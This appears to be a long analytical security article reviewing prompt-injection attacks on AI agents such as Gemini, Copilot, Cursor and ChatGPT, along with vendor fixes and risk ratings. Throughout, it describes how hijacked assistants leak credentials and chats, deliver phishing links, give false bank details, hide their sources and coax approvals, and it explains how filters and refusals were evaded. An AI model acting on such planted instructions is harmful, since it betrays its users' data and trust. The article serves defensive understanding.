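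Cursor added Auto-review in version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026 according to VibecodedThis's *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*. A second, smaller model checks whether each call fits the user's request, unless the call is on the user's approved list or confined to the sandbox. The model can read project files first. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer or ask the user to approve the call anyway.

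*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor tested this reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own developers and on invented cases in which an agent read secrets or followed untrusted instructions. The reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks and interrupts about 7 percent of chats at least once, so it rarely disrupts work. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of attacks it catches, which a company would need to know to judge its security.

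Simakov's ticket would be hard for the reviewer to judge, because the developer has asked the agent to deal with a bug and opening a debugging page seems to fit that request. The reviewer might detect the credentials in the address, or the ticket might mislead it as it misled the agent. Cursor warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and isn't a security boundary.

According to the September 2026 version of Cursor's *Agent Security*, each MCP tool call needs the user's approval before it runs. Under Auto-review, now the default for new users, the second model can give that approval instead. The same page lists fetching a link directly among the few network requests that Cursor's tools still make.

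Companies can add their own stricter checks. Cursor lets them run a small program, called a hook, before the agent reads a file or runs a command, and the hook can block the action. One of Cursor's example hooks denies access to any file containing text in the format of a GitHub key. A ticket that calls the key an apple would not get around this hook, because it checks the contents of the file, not the wording of the ticket. Such a hook protects only the kinds of secret it was written to detect.

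Another change may have made Cursor more exposed. Theory Delta, a field guide to AI tools, reports that Cursor introduced agents called Automations in March 2026. According to the guide, they start in response to events in other services, such as a new bug report or Slack message, and approve all their own actions. PromptArmor's *Securing Cursor* lists the content of those events among the untrusted material that Cursor reads. If the guide is right about the approvals, an attacker whose text reached one of those services would no longer have to wait for a developer to ask Cursor about it.

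## Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In Zenity's demonstrations on Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the hijacked assistants gave their own users false answers, which caused harm only if the users acted on them. They didn't send out secrets, as ChatGPT had, or rewrite records, as Einstein had. Of the attacks on his list, Bargury labelled only these two one-click.

Gemini can read a user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive to answer questions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a different product from Copilot Studio, searches the user's mail, Teams chats and company files. A stranger can get text into the data either assistant reads by sending the user an email or a calendar invitation.

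### False bank details and a phishing link

*Pwn the Enterprise* lists two demonstrations on Gemini. In one, the attacker emails the victim instructions that take effect when the victim asks for a summary of their mail. Gemini then tries to persuade the victim to click a phishing link. In the other, the victim asks for a supplier's bank details and Gemini gives them the attacker's. Bargury writes that an attacker can prepare for any question, so they could pick one the victim is likely to ask just before making a payment.

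The first is ordinary phishing delivered through a more trusted source. An employee who would ignore a link from a stranger may follow it when it appears in an answer from software their employer provides.

The one-click label suits the bank details less well, because looking up an account number and paying an invoice is routine work in an accounts department, and Gemini's answer may look normal. A company can still protect itself by phoning the supplier before paying into a new account, a common rule against invoice fraud. Employees would have to apply that rule to their own assistant's answers too.

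### The 2024 attacks on Copilot

Bargury said the attacks he had shown on Copilot in 2024 now worked on Gemini. They still worked on Copilot as well.

The slides from the earlier talk, Black Hat's *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, start with an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account. Copilot helped the attacker search the company's data and write targeted phishing messages to colleagues. But at this point in the talk, Bargury still listed getting in as an outsider and getting data out as failures.

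He then found that he could reach Copilot from outside the company through Teams or email. Teams lets people in other organisations message a company's employees, and Copilot read those messages without distinguishing them from internal ones.

Microsoft had built several defenses into Copilot, which could end a suspicious conversation, could reach the web only through Bing, and didn't show web links or images in its answers. Bargury wrote the injected text as if the user had just given Copilot the wrong instructions and was correcting them. Sharbat used a similar pretense on Copilot Studio the following year.

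In one example, a user asks how to open an administration page for a Microsoft product. The injected text makes Copilot search Bing for the attacker's website, hide the results and end its answer with a numbered reference. The reference apparently leads to the attacker's site, although Copilot wrote no link.

Another example applied the trick to bank details for a supplier called TechCorp Solutions. Copilot normally cites the emails or files behind an answer, which could have led a careful user to the attacker's message. But the injected text could also control which citation appeared, so the user would get a false account number with a citation the attacker had chosen.

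Bargury called this remote Copilot execution, after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own programs on someone else's computer. The name slightly overstates the attacker's control. The attacker could decide what Copilot searched for and answered, but only with the functions Copilot already had, and only after the user asked a question the attacker had guessed.

Copilot users could also lose data through a single click. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot fetch sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

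Bargury wrote that his team would attack Copilot through the calendar in the 2025 demonstration, but the caption of the published video describes an email. An outsider sends the email, and the victim never opens it. When asked for an email summary, Copilot replies with a phishing link. *Pwn the Enterprise* does not give the email's wording or a success rate, so the demonstration shows only that Copilot still sometimes followed instructions in an outsider's email a year after the first demonstration.

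### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed at the same conferences that a hijacked Gemini could take actions as well as give the kind of bad advice seen in Zenity's demonstrations. According to TechIntelPro, their talk was on the Black Hat programme for 6 August 2025, the same day as Zenity's. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* reported from the session. DEF CON's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) records that they gave the talk again on 10 August.

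*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that begins with a meeting invitation whose title contains instructions. The attacker needs only the victim's email address. A Google Calendar setting controls whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The researchers expect most people to keep the default, and note that some attackers, such as a jealous spouse or a boss, would count as known senders.

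The attacker's event title has no effect until the victim asks Gemini something like "what are my next events?" Gemini's main model, called the orchestrator, passes the question to a calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns a list. Gemini has to read the titles to list the events, so an ordinary question is enough to bring the attacker's text into its context. The researchers began their titles with markers that made the list appear to have ended, a trick Zenity also used.

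The victim might notice a meeting with a long and peculiar name. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the display shows only five events, so an attacker could send six invitations to keep the malicious one under "Show more". Gemini still reads the hidden invitation. Einstein also passed records to the model that it did not display.

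### Waiting for "thanks"

Google had tried to stop an attack on one agent from spreading to another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent passed on only its output, not its context. But the calendar agent's output included the event titles, so the attacker's text reached the orchestrator, which could start any other agent.

The text instructed Gemini to act only after the user wrote something like "thanks" or "great". People often end an exchange that way, and the delay bypassed the safeguard against one agent triggering another. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the orchestrator started the Google Home agent and opened the apartment's windows. The researchers also turned on the boiler and the lights. Zenity's prompt mine in Einstein used the same kind of delay.

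On Android phones, Gemini could also open apps and web addresses. One invitation made it join a Zoom meeting that the attacker controlled, which streamed video of the victim. Others made it open a web page that revealed the victim's rough location from their IP address, or start downloading a file. Another invitation's title made Gemini delete a random calendar event. The calendar agent could already delete events, so this attack needed no second agent.

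The researchers also stole data with two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address that ended in the names of the victim's meetings. The second made it open that address when the victim said thanks. The phone's browser then sent the names of six meetings to a server that logged the request. The researchers also used an email, instead of an invitation, to extract the subject line of another message in the inbox.

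Nassi and colleagues call this a half-click attack because the victim has to ask about meetings or email, but does so several times a day anyway. It is zero-click in Bargury's looser sense. His one-click label therefore describes the attack Zenity chose to demonstrate on Gemini, which was vulnerable to worse attacks in early 2025.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and home, and they don't say how often each attack worked. They count 14 outcomes, but for some of them the paper doesn't describe a new demonstration. They credit planting disinformation in Gemini's memory to an earlier post by Rehberger, and they discuss a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts as something attackers could build from the email theft. The window attack also requires the victim's windows to be connected to Google Home, and few people have such windows.

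### How the researchers rated the risk

The researchers rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risk, which is the paper's best-known figure. They adapted their method from a security standard for cars, scoring each threat for impact and likelihood and using a table to convert the scores into a risk level.

The researchers rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage of each attack and used the worst of the four as its impact. They rated opening a window as critical because someone outside could photograph the victim at home, although they rated the danger of burglary one step lower.

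The researchers rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. An attacker needs only a laptop (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day's preparation (3). The attack can be made at any time (3) and relies on something the victim does often (2). The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as very likely. Nearly all the threats get this score because they all begin with the same kind of message.

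"Very likely" is a misleading name for the top category because the averages measure how easy an attack is to prepare. They don't include how often Gemini follows the planted text or how many people would want to open a stranger's windows.

The 73 percent figure doesn't quite match the paper's own list either, where 10 of the 14 risks, or 71 percent, are high or above. It may come from an earlier tally, since the DEF CON abstract counts 15 exploits and 11 out of 15 would give 73 percent.

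The reassuring half of the assessment has a larger problem. The researchers estimated that a set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below. These included isolating the agents from each other, asking the user to confirm actions, and comparing what Gemini does with and without the outside text. They assumed that getting past them all would take doctoral-level skill, a cluster of specialised processors, knowledge of how the defences work and months of preparation. These assumptions bring the average down to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely".

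If the attacker needed only one server instead of a cluster, the average would be 1.33. The attack would become "moderately likely", and every threat with a critical impact would return to high. The researchers didn't test how much effort an attacker would need, so this result depends heavily on a guess.

### Google's layered defences

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google's layered defences include classifiers that look for injected instructions and security reminders meant to keep the model to the user's task. Gemini also removes suspicious web addresses, asks users to confirm sensitive actions and notifies them about attacks it has dealt with. According to the paper, these measures either didn't work or weren't in place during the researchers' tests.

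In a statement printed with the paper, Google says it sped up this work because of the report. It extended confirmations to risky actions that involve Workspace data, other apps or household devices, improved its detection of unsafe links and deployed a classifier for malicious instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks with many variations and concluded that the defences held, though it gives no figures. It also called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's live products.

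Asking users for confirmation would have helped most against the attacks on the home and the phone. If Gemini's software needs the user's approval before it opens a window, the planted text can't open one on its own, and a person who has only said "thanks" would probably wonder why the request appeared. Removing unsafe links could stop both the theft through the browser and Zenity's phishing link.

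False bank details are harder to stop. Gemini only has to read mail and answer a question, as it normally does, so there is no risky action to confirm and no link to remove. Only the classifier or the model itself can keep the attacker's account number from reaching the user.

Bargury lists the Gemini ticket as closed after more than 90 days, but Google told SecurityWeek that it had "recently deployed new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue". Google also considers such attacks rare in practice. The two accounts could both be true if Google closed Zenity's report while it built general protections. However, neither company published a test of Zenity's two demonstrations against the new defences, and Google's claim is harder to accept for the demonstration involving bank details than for the one involving a link.

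### EchoLeak

Two months before Zenity's talk, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data without the user following a link or any bad advice. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker sent an employee one email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about some ordinary subject, Copilot sent company data to the attacker.

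*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes each of the protections the attack had to bypass. The researchers got past the first, a prompt-injection classifier, by writing the email as if its instructions were for the person receiving it and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such classifiers are hard to train because injected instructions can take so many forms and there are few good collections of real ones.

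Copilot then had to find the email. For each question, it retrieves passages that seem relevant rather than reading the whole mailbox. Systems like this commonly convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists, and fetch the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would come up for only a few questions.

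The researchers wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to subjects such as hiring procedures, questions for HR and leave of absence. Each section repeated the attack instructions. If the software splits the email into passages, an employee's question about any of these subjects may bring one of those passages into the model's context. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering questions from retrieved text. He reports that it worked for various topics but gives no success rate.

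Once in the context, the instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and add it to the address of an image. Zenity got API keys out of ChatGPT in the same way, but Microsoft had two defences. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites.

The first of these recognised only links written in the usual way. Markdown also allows a short label in the text with the address on a separate line, and Copilot didn't remove links or images written like that.

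Getting around the list of approved sites took longer. The researchers found a SharePoint address that would forward a request to another server, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found a Teams address that needed no invitation. The browser could request the image through Teams because Teams was on the list. Teams then fetched the image from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data. Because the data went out through Microsoft's own service, the researchers didn't need to buy an expired domain, as Noma did to get around Salesforce's list.

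The email also included an instruction to its supposed reader never to mention it, for compliance reasons. Copilot left the email out of its references, so the employee was less likely to find out where the odd image had come from.

Ravia claims that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete damage without depending on specific user behaviour. Ravia bases this on a comparison with earlier attacks, and says that in those the user had to point the assistant at a malicious source or the attacker could extract only limited data. With EchoLeak, the employee still had to ask Copilot something, so the attack is zero-click in Bargury's sense but not in the strict one.

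The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, which consisted of the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. It couldn't reach the whole mailbox at once, so an employee who asked about the leave policy would expose much less than one who had just asked about a planned merger.

Ravia argues that the fault lies in letting text from outside the company direct the model towards data inside it, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". Aim sells a guardrail meant to detect this. The idea is useful even without the product, because it focuses on where an instruction came from and what data it targets, rather than on whether the wording looks like an attack. The EchoLeak email was worded like a message for a person, but an outside sender has no good reason to request the most sensitive item in someone else's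 conversation.

### Microsoft's response

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw hadn't affected any customers and that they didn't need to do anything. It also promised further protections, without saying what they were or what it had already changed.

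Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both list an attack as requiring no user interaction.

Microsoft treated Zenity's demonstration differently from EchoLeak. Bargury lists the Copilot report as closed after more than 90 days, the same status as the Gemini report. SecurityWeek printed replies from Google and Salesforce, but none from Microsoft. The difference in treatment makes some sense, because EchoLeak involved definite mistakes in ordinary software that programmers can correct, such as a filter that missed one way of writing a link. Zenity's attack only needed Copilot to act on a misleading email. If Microsoft's patch mainly closed routes for data to leave, it would have stopped EchoLeak but left Copilot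 just as easy to mislead in August.

Microsoft has since written that it keeps adding protections against prompt injection in Copilot, and that in several cases behaviour reported earlier "could no longer be reproduced". Those cases may include Zenity's attack, but the statement is too general to tell.

### Later findings

Researchers have continued to find flaws of this kind. Noma, the company behind ForcedLeak, published GeminiJack in 2025. In *Researchers Show How Calendar Invites Can Be Weaponized in Google Gemini*, Doyle (2026) reported that in January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another Gemini flaw, which an attacker could exploit through a standard calendar invitation. The disclosure came five months after Google said its new defences fixed this type of issue. SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, needed one click, and the vendor has since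 fixed it.

Some companies also mislead assistants' users to win sales. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries using more than 50 different prompts to tell AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In its example, a finance chief asks an assistant to research cloud computing suppliers. The method is close to Zenity's, although the goal is a sale rather than a bank transfer to a thief, and it too works only when the user takes the advice. Microsoft says that free tools make the method trivially easy to use.

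## What access the attacks gained and what they needed from the victim

All these attacks began with text from an outsider, but they differed in what the agent could reach and what the victim had to do first. The table compares Zenity's main demonstrations with Nassi and colleagues' calendar attack on Gemini. Zenity's attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot share a column because Bargury lists the same capabilities for both.

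| | ChatGPT with Google Drive | Copilot Studio agent | Salesforce Einstein | Cursor with Jira | Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot (Zenity) | Gemini calendar attack (Nassi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the text got in** | A document that the victim uploaded or the attacker shared | An email to a customer service inbox | Four cases sent through a public form | A support request that became a Jira ticket | An email or calendar invitation | The title of a calendar invitation |
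| **What the victim did** | Asked for a summary, or asked something that led ChatGPT to the document | Nothing | Asked for the open cases, then about the first one | Asked Cursor to deal with the ticket | Asked an ordinary question, then acted on the answer | Asked about upcoming events, then said thanks |
| **Whose permissions the agent used** | The victim's | Those of its connected tools; Zenity doesn't say whose account they used | The employee's | The developer's | The victim's | The victim's, including phone apps and home devices |
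| **What it read or changed** | API keys | A customer file of about 10 rows and dozens of CRM records | Contacts' email addresses | A login token; in a second test, dummy AWS credentials | The answer the victim saw | Windows, lights and boiler; names of meetings |
| **Way out for data** | An image address | An email to the attacker | None needed | A web address or a ticket comment | None needed | A web address that the phone opened |
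| **Lasting effect** | Keys work until the owner cancels them; other demonstrations planted memories | None shown, but the attacker could email again | False addresses stay until someone corrects them | Stolen credentials work until they expire or the owner cancels them | None shown | One version deleted a calendar event |
| **Required set-up** | Google Drive connected to ChatGPT | An inbox open to strangers; tools for reading records and sending email | A public form or support address; an added action for editing contacts | Jira connected to Cursor; outside requests that flow into Jira; auto-run | Access to the victim's email or calendar | Invitations that appear automatically; for the home attack, connected devices |
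| **Where the test ran** | Live ChatGPT, with the researchers playing the victim | Zenity's replica on Microsoft's live platform | Live Einstein; Zenity doesn't say whose records | Live Cursor, starting from a ticket already in Jira | Live assistants; Zenity doesn't describe the accounts | Live Gemini, with the researchers' own accounts and home |

The attacks that depended least on a company's set-up mostly did the least harm by themselves. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury lists every Gemini user as vulnerable, but his Gemini demonstrations only produced bad advice. The thefts from Cursor and Copilot Studio and the changes in Einstein depended on how a company had set up its inboxes, forms and tools. ChatGPT is the exception, because connecting Google Drive was enough to expose the keys stored there.

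In most cases the agent had the same access as the victim, so the damage depended on who the victim was. A junior salesperson who triggered the Einstein attack would expose fewer contacts than a sales director. The Copilot Studio agent, however, had the same access no matter who emailed it.

### How far the zero-click label holds

Of the six products Zenity attacked, only Copilot Studio was open to a strictly zero-click attack. The agent started when the email arrived, even if nobody at the company was at work.

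The attacks on Einstein and on Gemini's calendar needed a person to ask an ordinary question, but that person didn't know the planted item existed.

The victim did more in the Cursor attack, because the developer directed the agent to the malicious ticket. Bargury's list nevertheless describes any developer who uses Cursor with the Jira server as vulnerable, and The Decoder reported that a ticket could run code in Cursor without any user action. Neither mentions auto-run, which had to be enabled for the theft to happen automatically.

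Accounts of the ChatGPT attack differ on what it needed from the victim. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of a document that looked like a company policy on meetings and contained a hidden 300-word prompt. The attacker shared it to the victim's Drive. The subject probably mattered, since a question about a meeting would be more likely to bring up a document about meetings. Bargury told WIRED that "we just need your email, we share the document with you, and that's it" (quoted in Futurism's *Poisoned Invite*). But the theft still couldn't happen until the victim asked ChatGPT a question.

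In Zenity's demonstrations on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacks caused harm only if the victim followed a phishing link or paid the wrong account. Zenity Labs also tried one-click and zero-click attacks on ChatGPT, using a file that looked like a job candidate's CV. In every version, the victim asks ChatGPT for a summary. In the one-click version, the victim then clicks a link in the answer, agrees to authorise something and types a password into a fake login page. In the zero-click versions, the victim gets a blank answer while ChatGPT sends its stored memories or the whole conversation to the attacker.

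Zenity defends the label by arguing that the victim can take no useful precaution. *Pwn the Enterprise* says of the ChatGPT attack that "A layperson has no way to protect themselves." This is reasonable for hidden text, because a careful person could read the visible document and still miss the instructions. The argument is weaker for an uploaded file, because Zenity Labs says in its own post on the CV attack that the victim didn't bother to check what was in the file, which suggests that the victim could have done something.

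Other security companies vary in what they count as zero-click. Radware counts sharing a file with ChatGPT as a click. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, from August 2026, defines zero-click as requiring no action outside the victim's "normal workflow", which is close to Bargury's meaning. Adversa AI describes Zenity's newer attacks on AI browsers as "properly zero-click", although they start with a request to summarise an inbox.

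The objection to this usage is that "zero-click" suggests an attack that succeeds on delivery, whereas an attack that depends on the user asking a question may not run for weeks, or at all. WHY2025's *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), an abstract for another version of Zenity's talk, divides the attacks into those that need "one bad click" and those that work with "no user interaction". The attacks on three of the six products, ChatGPT, Einstein and Cursor, fit neither description because they needed user interaction but no click on a bad link.

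Recording the exact trigger of an attack is more useful for judging risk than deciding whether the attack counts as zero-click. An attack that works only when someone asks an assistant a question poses little risk to a company whose staff rarely use the assistant, but an agent that automatically reads an inbox is exposed even when no one is using it.

The difference shrinks when the attacker has many targets and the trigger is common. Suppose an attacker emails 500 employees, and one in ten asks an assistant to summarize new mail that day. About 50 assistants would read the attacker's text, even though each attack needed its victim to act. A Jira ticket might reach only one developer, who might fix the bug without asking Cursor.

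### What "full control" and "entire CRM" meant

Bargury writes that the attacker gains "full control" over the victim's ChatGPT. The attacker could steer its answers and make it use the tools it already had, which was enough to take keys, memories and conversations. But ChatGPT could search only the accounts the victim had connected, and the attacker couldn't log in as the victim.

The one-click attack with the CV could have given the attacker more control than attacks that needed less from the victim. It collected the victim's email address and password, so the attacker might have been able to log in and use the account directly.

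Zenity Labs says the Copilot Studio attack took the imaginary company's "entire CRM". CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the replica agent used a Salesforce test sandbox. The agent's Salesforce tool retrieved records, so the demonstration showed that an outsider could read customer data through it, but not change or delete any.

The Einstein attack changed only email addresses, although Zenity Labs claims "full CRM compromise" on its summary page. Zenity didn't show the attacker copying sales records or reaching anything the employee couldn't.

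According to the same page, attackers could use Teams messages and shared documents to steal past chats from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the only Copilot demonstration in Bargury's 2025 list ends with a phishing link. The page may draw on Zenity's 2024 work, though a reader could easily assume that everything on it was shown at the 2025 conferences.

Another claim in the Black Hat abstract, "In-and-out with a single prompt", fits only some of the attacks. One document was enough for ChatGPT, but the Copilot Studio attack took several emails and the Einstein attack needed four planted cases. The abstract also says "no phishing", but two demonstrations used an assistant to deliver a phishing link.

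An agent limited to one employee's access can still expose a great deal if that employee is a finance director or a developer with keys to the company's servers. A company can estimate its own worst case better from the accounts and tools it has given each agent than from the size of Zenity's test database.

### Thousands of agents, hundreds of forms

Bargury also tried to show how many targets an attacker could find. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity used a tool called powerpwn to find more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It also found hundreds of web forms that create Salesforce cases and hundreds of email addresses that open Jira tickets. It found the forms and addresses by Google dorking, which means writing precise search queries to find pages that ordinary searches tend to miss.

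These are counts of possible entry points. An agent that answers strangers' questions might have access to a customer database or only to a list of opening hours. Bargury doesn't say how many of the 3,500 agents read email, held private data or could send messages to outsiders. Zenity didn't report attacking any of them.

The other two counts are even worse estimates of how many companies were vulnerable. A public form or ticket mailbox made a company vulnerable only if it also had the rest of the set-up in the table, such as an action for editing contacts in Einstein or a developer using Cursor with auto-run.

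The counts aren't upper limits either, because a search engine can't list an inbox whose address appears only in a contract or an email signature. A stranger who learns that address may still be able to write to the inbox. The figures therefore don't show how many companies were vulnerable.

SecurityWeek accurately wrote that over 3,000 agent instances "have been found", but some reports treated the agents counted as vulnerable. Morgan, writing for Salesforce Ben, described more than 3,000 agents as at risk of leaking their internal tools, and CX Today wrote that over 3,500 remained "wide open" to similar attacks. Zenity's scan could support Morgan's description only if all those agents would answer an attacker's questions about their tools, and CX Today's only if they would all obey injected instructions.

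*Major AI agents found vulnerable to hijacking, study finds* incorrectly said that Copilot Studio had leaked CRM databases "from over 3,000 agents". The demonstration took data from one agent, which Zenity had built for the purpose. The mistake probably came from combining two separate findings, since Morgan's article mentions the leaked CRM data and the 3,000 agents in consecutive sentences.

Tenet Security's later test with fake error reports gave stronger evidence because, as Hackread reported, real companies' agents ran its code.

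Adversa AI scored 100 agents in production and found that 98 percent combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to act on the outside world. These are essentially Willison's three conditions for theft. The result suggests that the conditions are common, but Adversa AI sells agent security, and its score doesn't measure how often an injection works.

### How often the attacks worked

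Zenity's write-ups don't give a success rate for any of the attacks. A model can respond differently to the same text, so a video of one success shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

Zenity Labs reported some failures, but these don't show how often the attacks would work. Its first attempt on ChatGPT failed because OpenAI's check rejected the image address, which doesn't tell us how often ChatGPT would obey the hidden instructions.

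Cursor refused earlier drafts of Zenity Labs' attack, so the model had some resistance to obvious theft. These refusals show that the researchers needed several drafts, but they don't show how often the final one worked. An attacker could do this drafting on their own copy of Cursor, where the target company would never see the failures.

The write-ups on Copilot Studio and Einstein mention no refusals, but there may have been some, because researchers usually publish the version of an attack that worked.

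There is some evidence that these attacks are repeatable. Microsoft confirmed the Copilot Studio behaviour on its own systems. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version of ZombieAgent had a 100 percent success rate, though it doesn't say how many runs that covers. Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack the next day.

The Gemini calendar study also gives no success rates. According to its abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2025) in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, people often perceive the risk of such attacks as low. The filmed attacks are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but without those rates they can't show how much people underestimate it.

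A low success rate would protect an agent much less if the attacker could retry without waiting for an employee. If an email hijacked a customer service agent only 5 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 14 emails would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. A filter that recognised the wording would make the attempts less independent, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. Against Einstein or Cursor, the attacker would have to wait for an employee to act each time.

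## Which defences held and which failed

Microsoft and OpenAI paid Zenity bounties in 2025 and stopped the attacks it had reported, while Cursor's makers told customers to be careful about what they connected to it. The table compares the responses for the six products and is based mostly on the status notes in *Pwn the Enterprise*.

| Product | Time from report to fix | Bounty | What the vendor changed | How the vendor treated the report |
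|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT with Google Drive** | Unknown | $1,111 | Something that stopped Zenity's injection; OpenAI didn't say what | As a flaw |
| **Copilot Studio** | 62 days | $8,000 | Probably added a classifier that stopped Zenity's emails | As a critical flaw |
| **Salesforce Einstein** | About two months or more, if Salesforce's date is right | None listed | Salesforce claims a fix but hasn't described it | As a flaw |
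| **Cursor with Jira** | No fix | None listed | Nothing in response to the report | As a known risk of the servers customers choose |
| **Google Gemini** | Unknown | None listed | Added general defences against injection | As one case of a wider problem |
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | Unknown | None listed | Unknown | Closed the ticket without a public explanation |

Bargury marks the two reports that earned bounties as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". The words in brackets describe a narrow fix, in which the vendor blocks one attack text, for instance by training a classifier to recognise it. A broader fix removes the path the attack used, so that no wording leads to the same loss. Limiting the Copilot Studio agent's email tool to company addresses, for example, would have removed a path. A customer can often tell which fix a vendor has made by rewording the attack and trying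 again.

SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Lynch told Cursor's makers about her attacks on it, and that they added optional safeguards instead of fixing the problems. Customers who don't turn those safeguards on are still vulnerable.

### Soft and hard boundaries

In a 19 July 2025 post on the blog that also carries *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury explained why he distrusts fixes that block text. He began with SQL injection. To stop it, programmers learned to trace every route a visitor's text could take to a database command and to make the text harmless on each one. In some systems they can prove that no unprotected route exists. Bargury calls this kind of limit a hard boundary because ordinary software enforces it.

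Nobody can trace text through a language model in this way. If an agent reads a document and then searches the web, an observer can't know whether words from the document ended up in the search, or whether the document caused the search. AI companies therefore train models to ignore planted instructions, add warnings to the developer's standing instructions, or have another model screen the incoming text. Bargury calls these soft boundaries. They depend on a model's judgement, and he argues that some wording will always get past them. An attacker can do this while the model is working as designed, whereas getting past a hard boundary takes a flaw in the software.

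He sees some value in soft boundaries because they are easy to add and work across products from many makers, where nobody knows enough about the whole system to write a firm rule. His post shows ChatGPT refusing to save a malicious memory from a Google Drive document. He also gives the best counterargument to his own position, that AI companies may one day build a model capable enough to enforce a soft boundary strictly, and admits that scores on tests of these defences are rising.

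### How the argument fits the cases

Refusal training failed much as Bargury predicted. Cursor refused to look for API keys but agreed when the request called them "apples". In his July post, ChatGPT refused a malicious memory, but in August he published videos of it acting on memories his team had planted.

Classifiers have a mixed record. The one Microsoft apparently added to Copilot Studio stopped Zenity's original emails. EchoLeak got past a different Microsoft classifier, and in ShareLeak the data went out even after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour.

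These cases don't give a failure rate, but they do support Bargury's narrower claim that a persistent attacker can find wording that gets through.

An approval prompt always makes the agent wait for an answer, but a person has to give the right one. In Simakov's second test, the prompt stopped Cursor just before it sent the credentials. Lynch and Harang had a hijacked agent invent a reason for the developer to approve. In AgentForger, the attacker's instructions turned the approval requirement off.

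Hard boundaries failed too. Bargury's July post gives three examples from AI products: Einstein kept search results away from the model, Microsoft 365 Copilot didn't display images, and ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them. He allowed that each might be bypassed, and researchers had already found ways to bypass all three. Zenity's talk used two of these bypasses, the prompt mines in Einstein and the Azure address that ChatGPT accepted. Aim Labs had published the Copilot bypass, EchoLeak, in June.

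Each of these rules had a gap. Einstein's software withheld the records for only one turn before adding them to the conversation. Copilot's filter missed one way of writing an image address. Bargury describes ChatGPT's check as confirming that the user had supplied the image address and that nobody had composed it during the conversation. Such a check would have stopped the theft, because ChatGPT composed the address by adding the keys. The actual check was much weaker and accepted reputable hosts.

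These boundaries were incomplete, and the attackers got past them without having to persuade a model that an address or a record was safe. A hard boundary can fail because its designers overlooked a route, even if the code has no mistakes, so "software flaw" is not quite the right name for what went wrong. OpenAI's check worked as written when it accepted Azure addresses, and ChatGPT later applied its new rule about links exactly while the ZombieAgent attack spelled out a name one letter at a time.

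If every hard boundary that fails is judged to have been incomplete, no bypass could count against Bargury's argument. His argument can still be tested by what happens after a repair. Once OpenAI checked whole addresses instead of hosts, an attacker gained nothing by rewording the instructions in Zenity's document and had to find a different gap in the software. By contrast, a classifier that has learned to recognise one email may still miss the next version of it.

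A setting designed to limit the damage from injection can close one gap and still leave others. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported that crafted content could get past Lockdown Mode and take chat data through a flaw in how ChatGPT previews web pages. OpenAI has patched the flaw, which fits Bargury's account of how hard boundaries fail.

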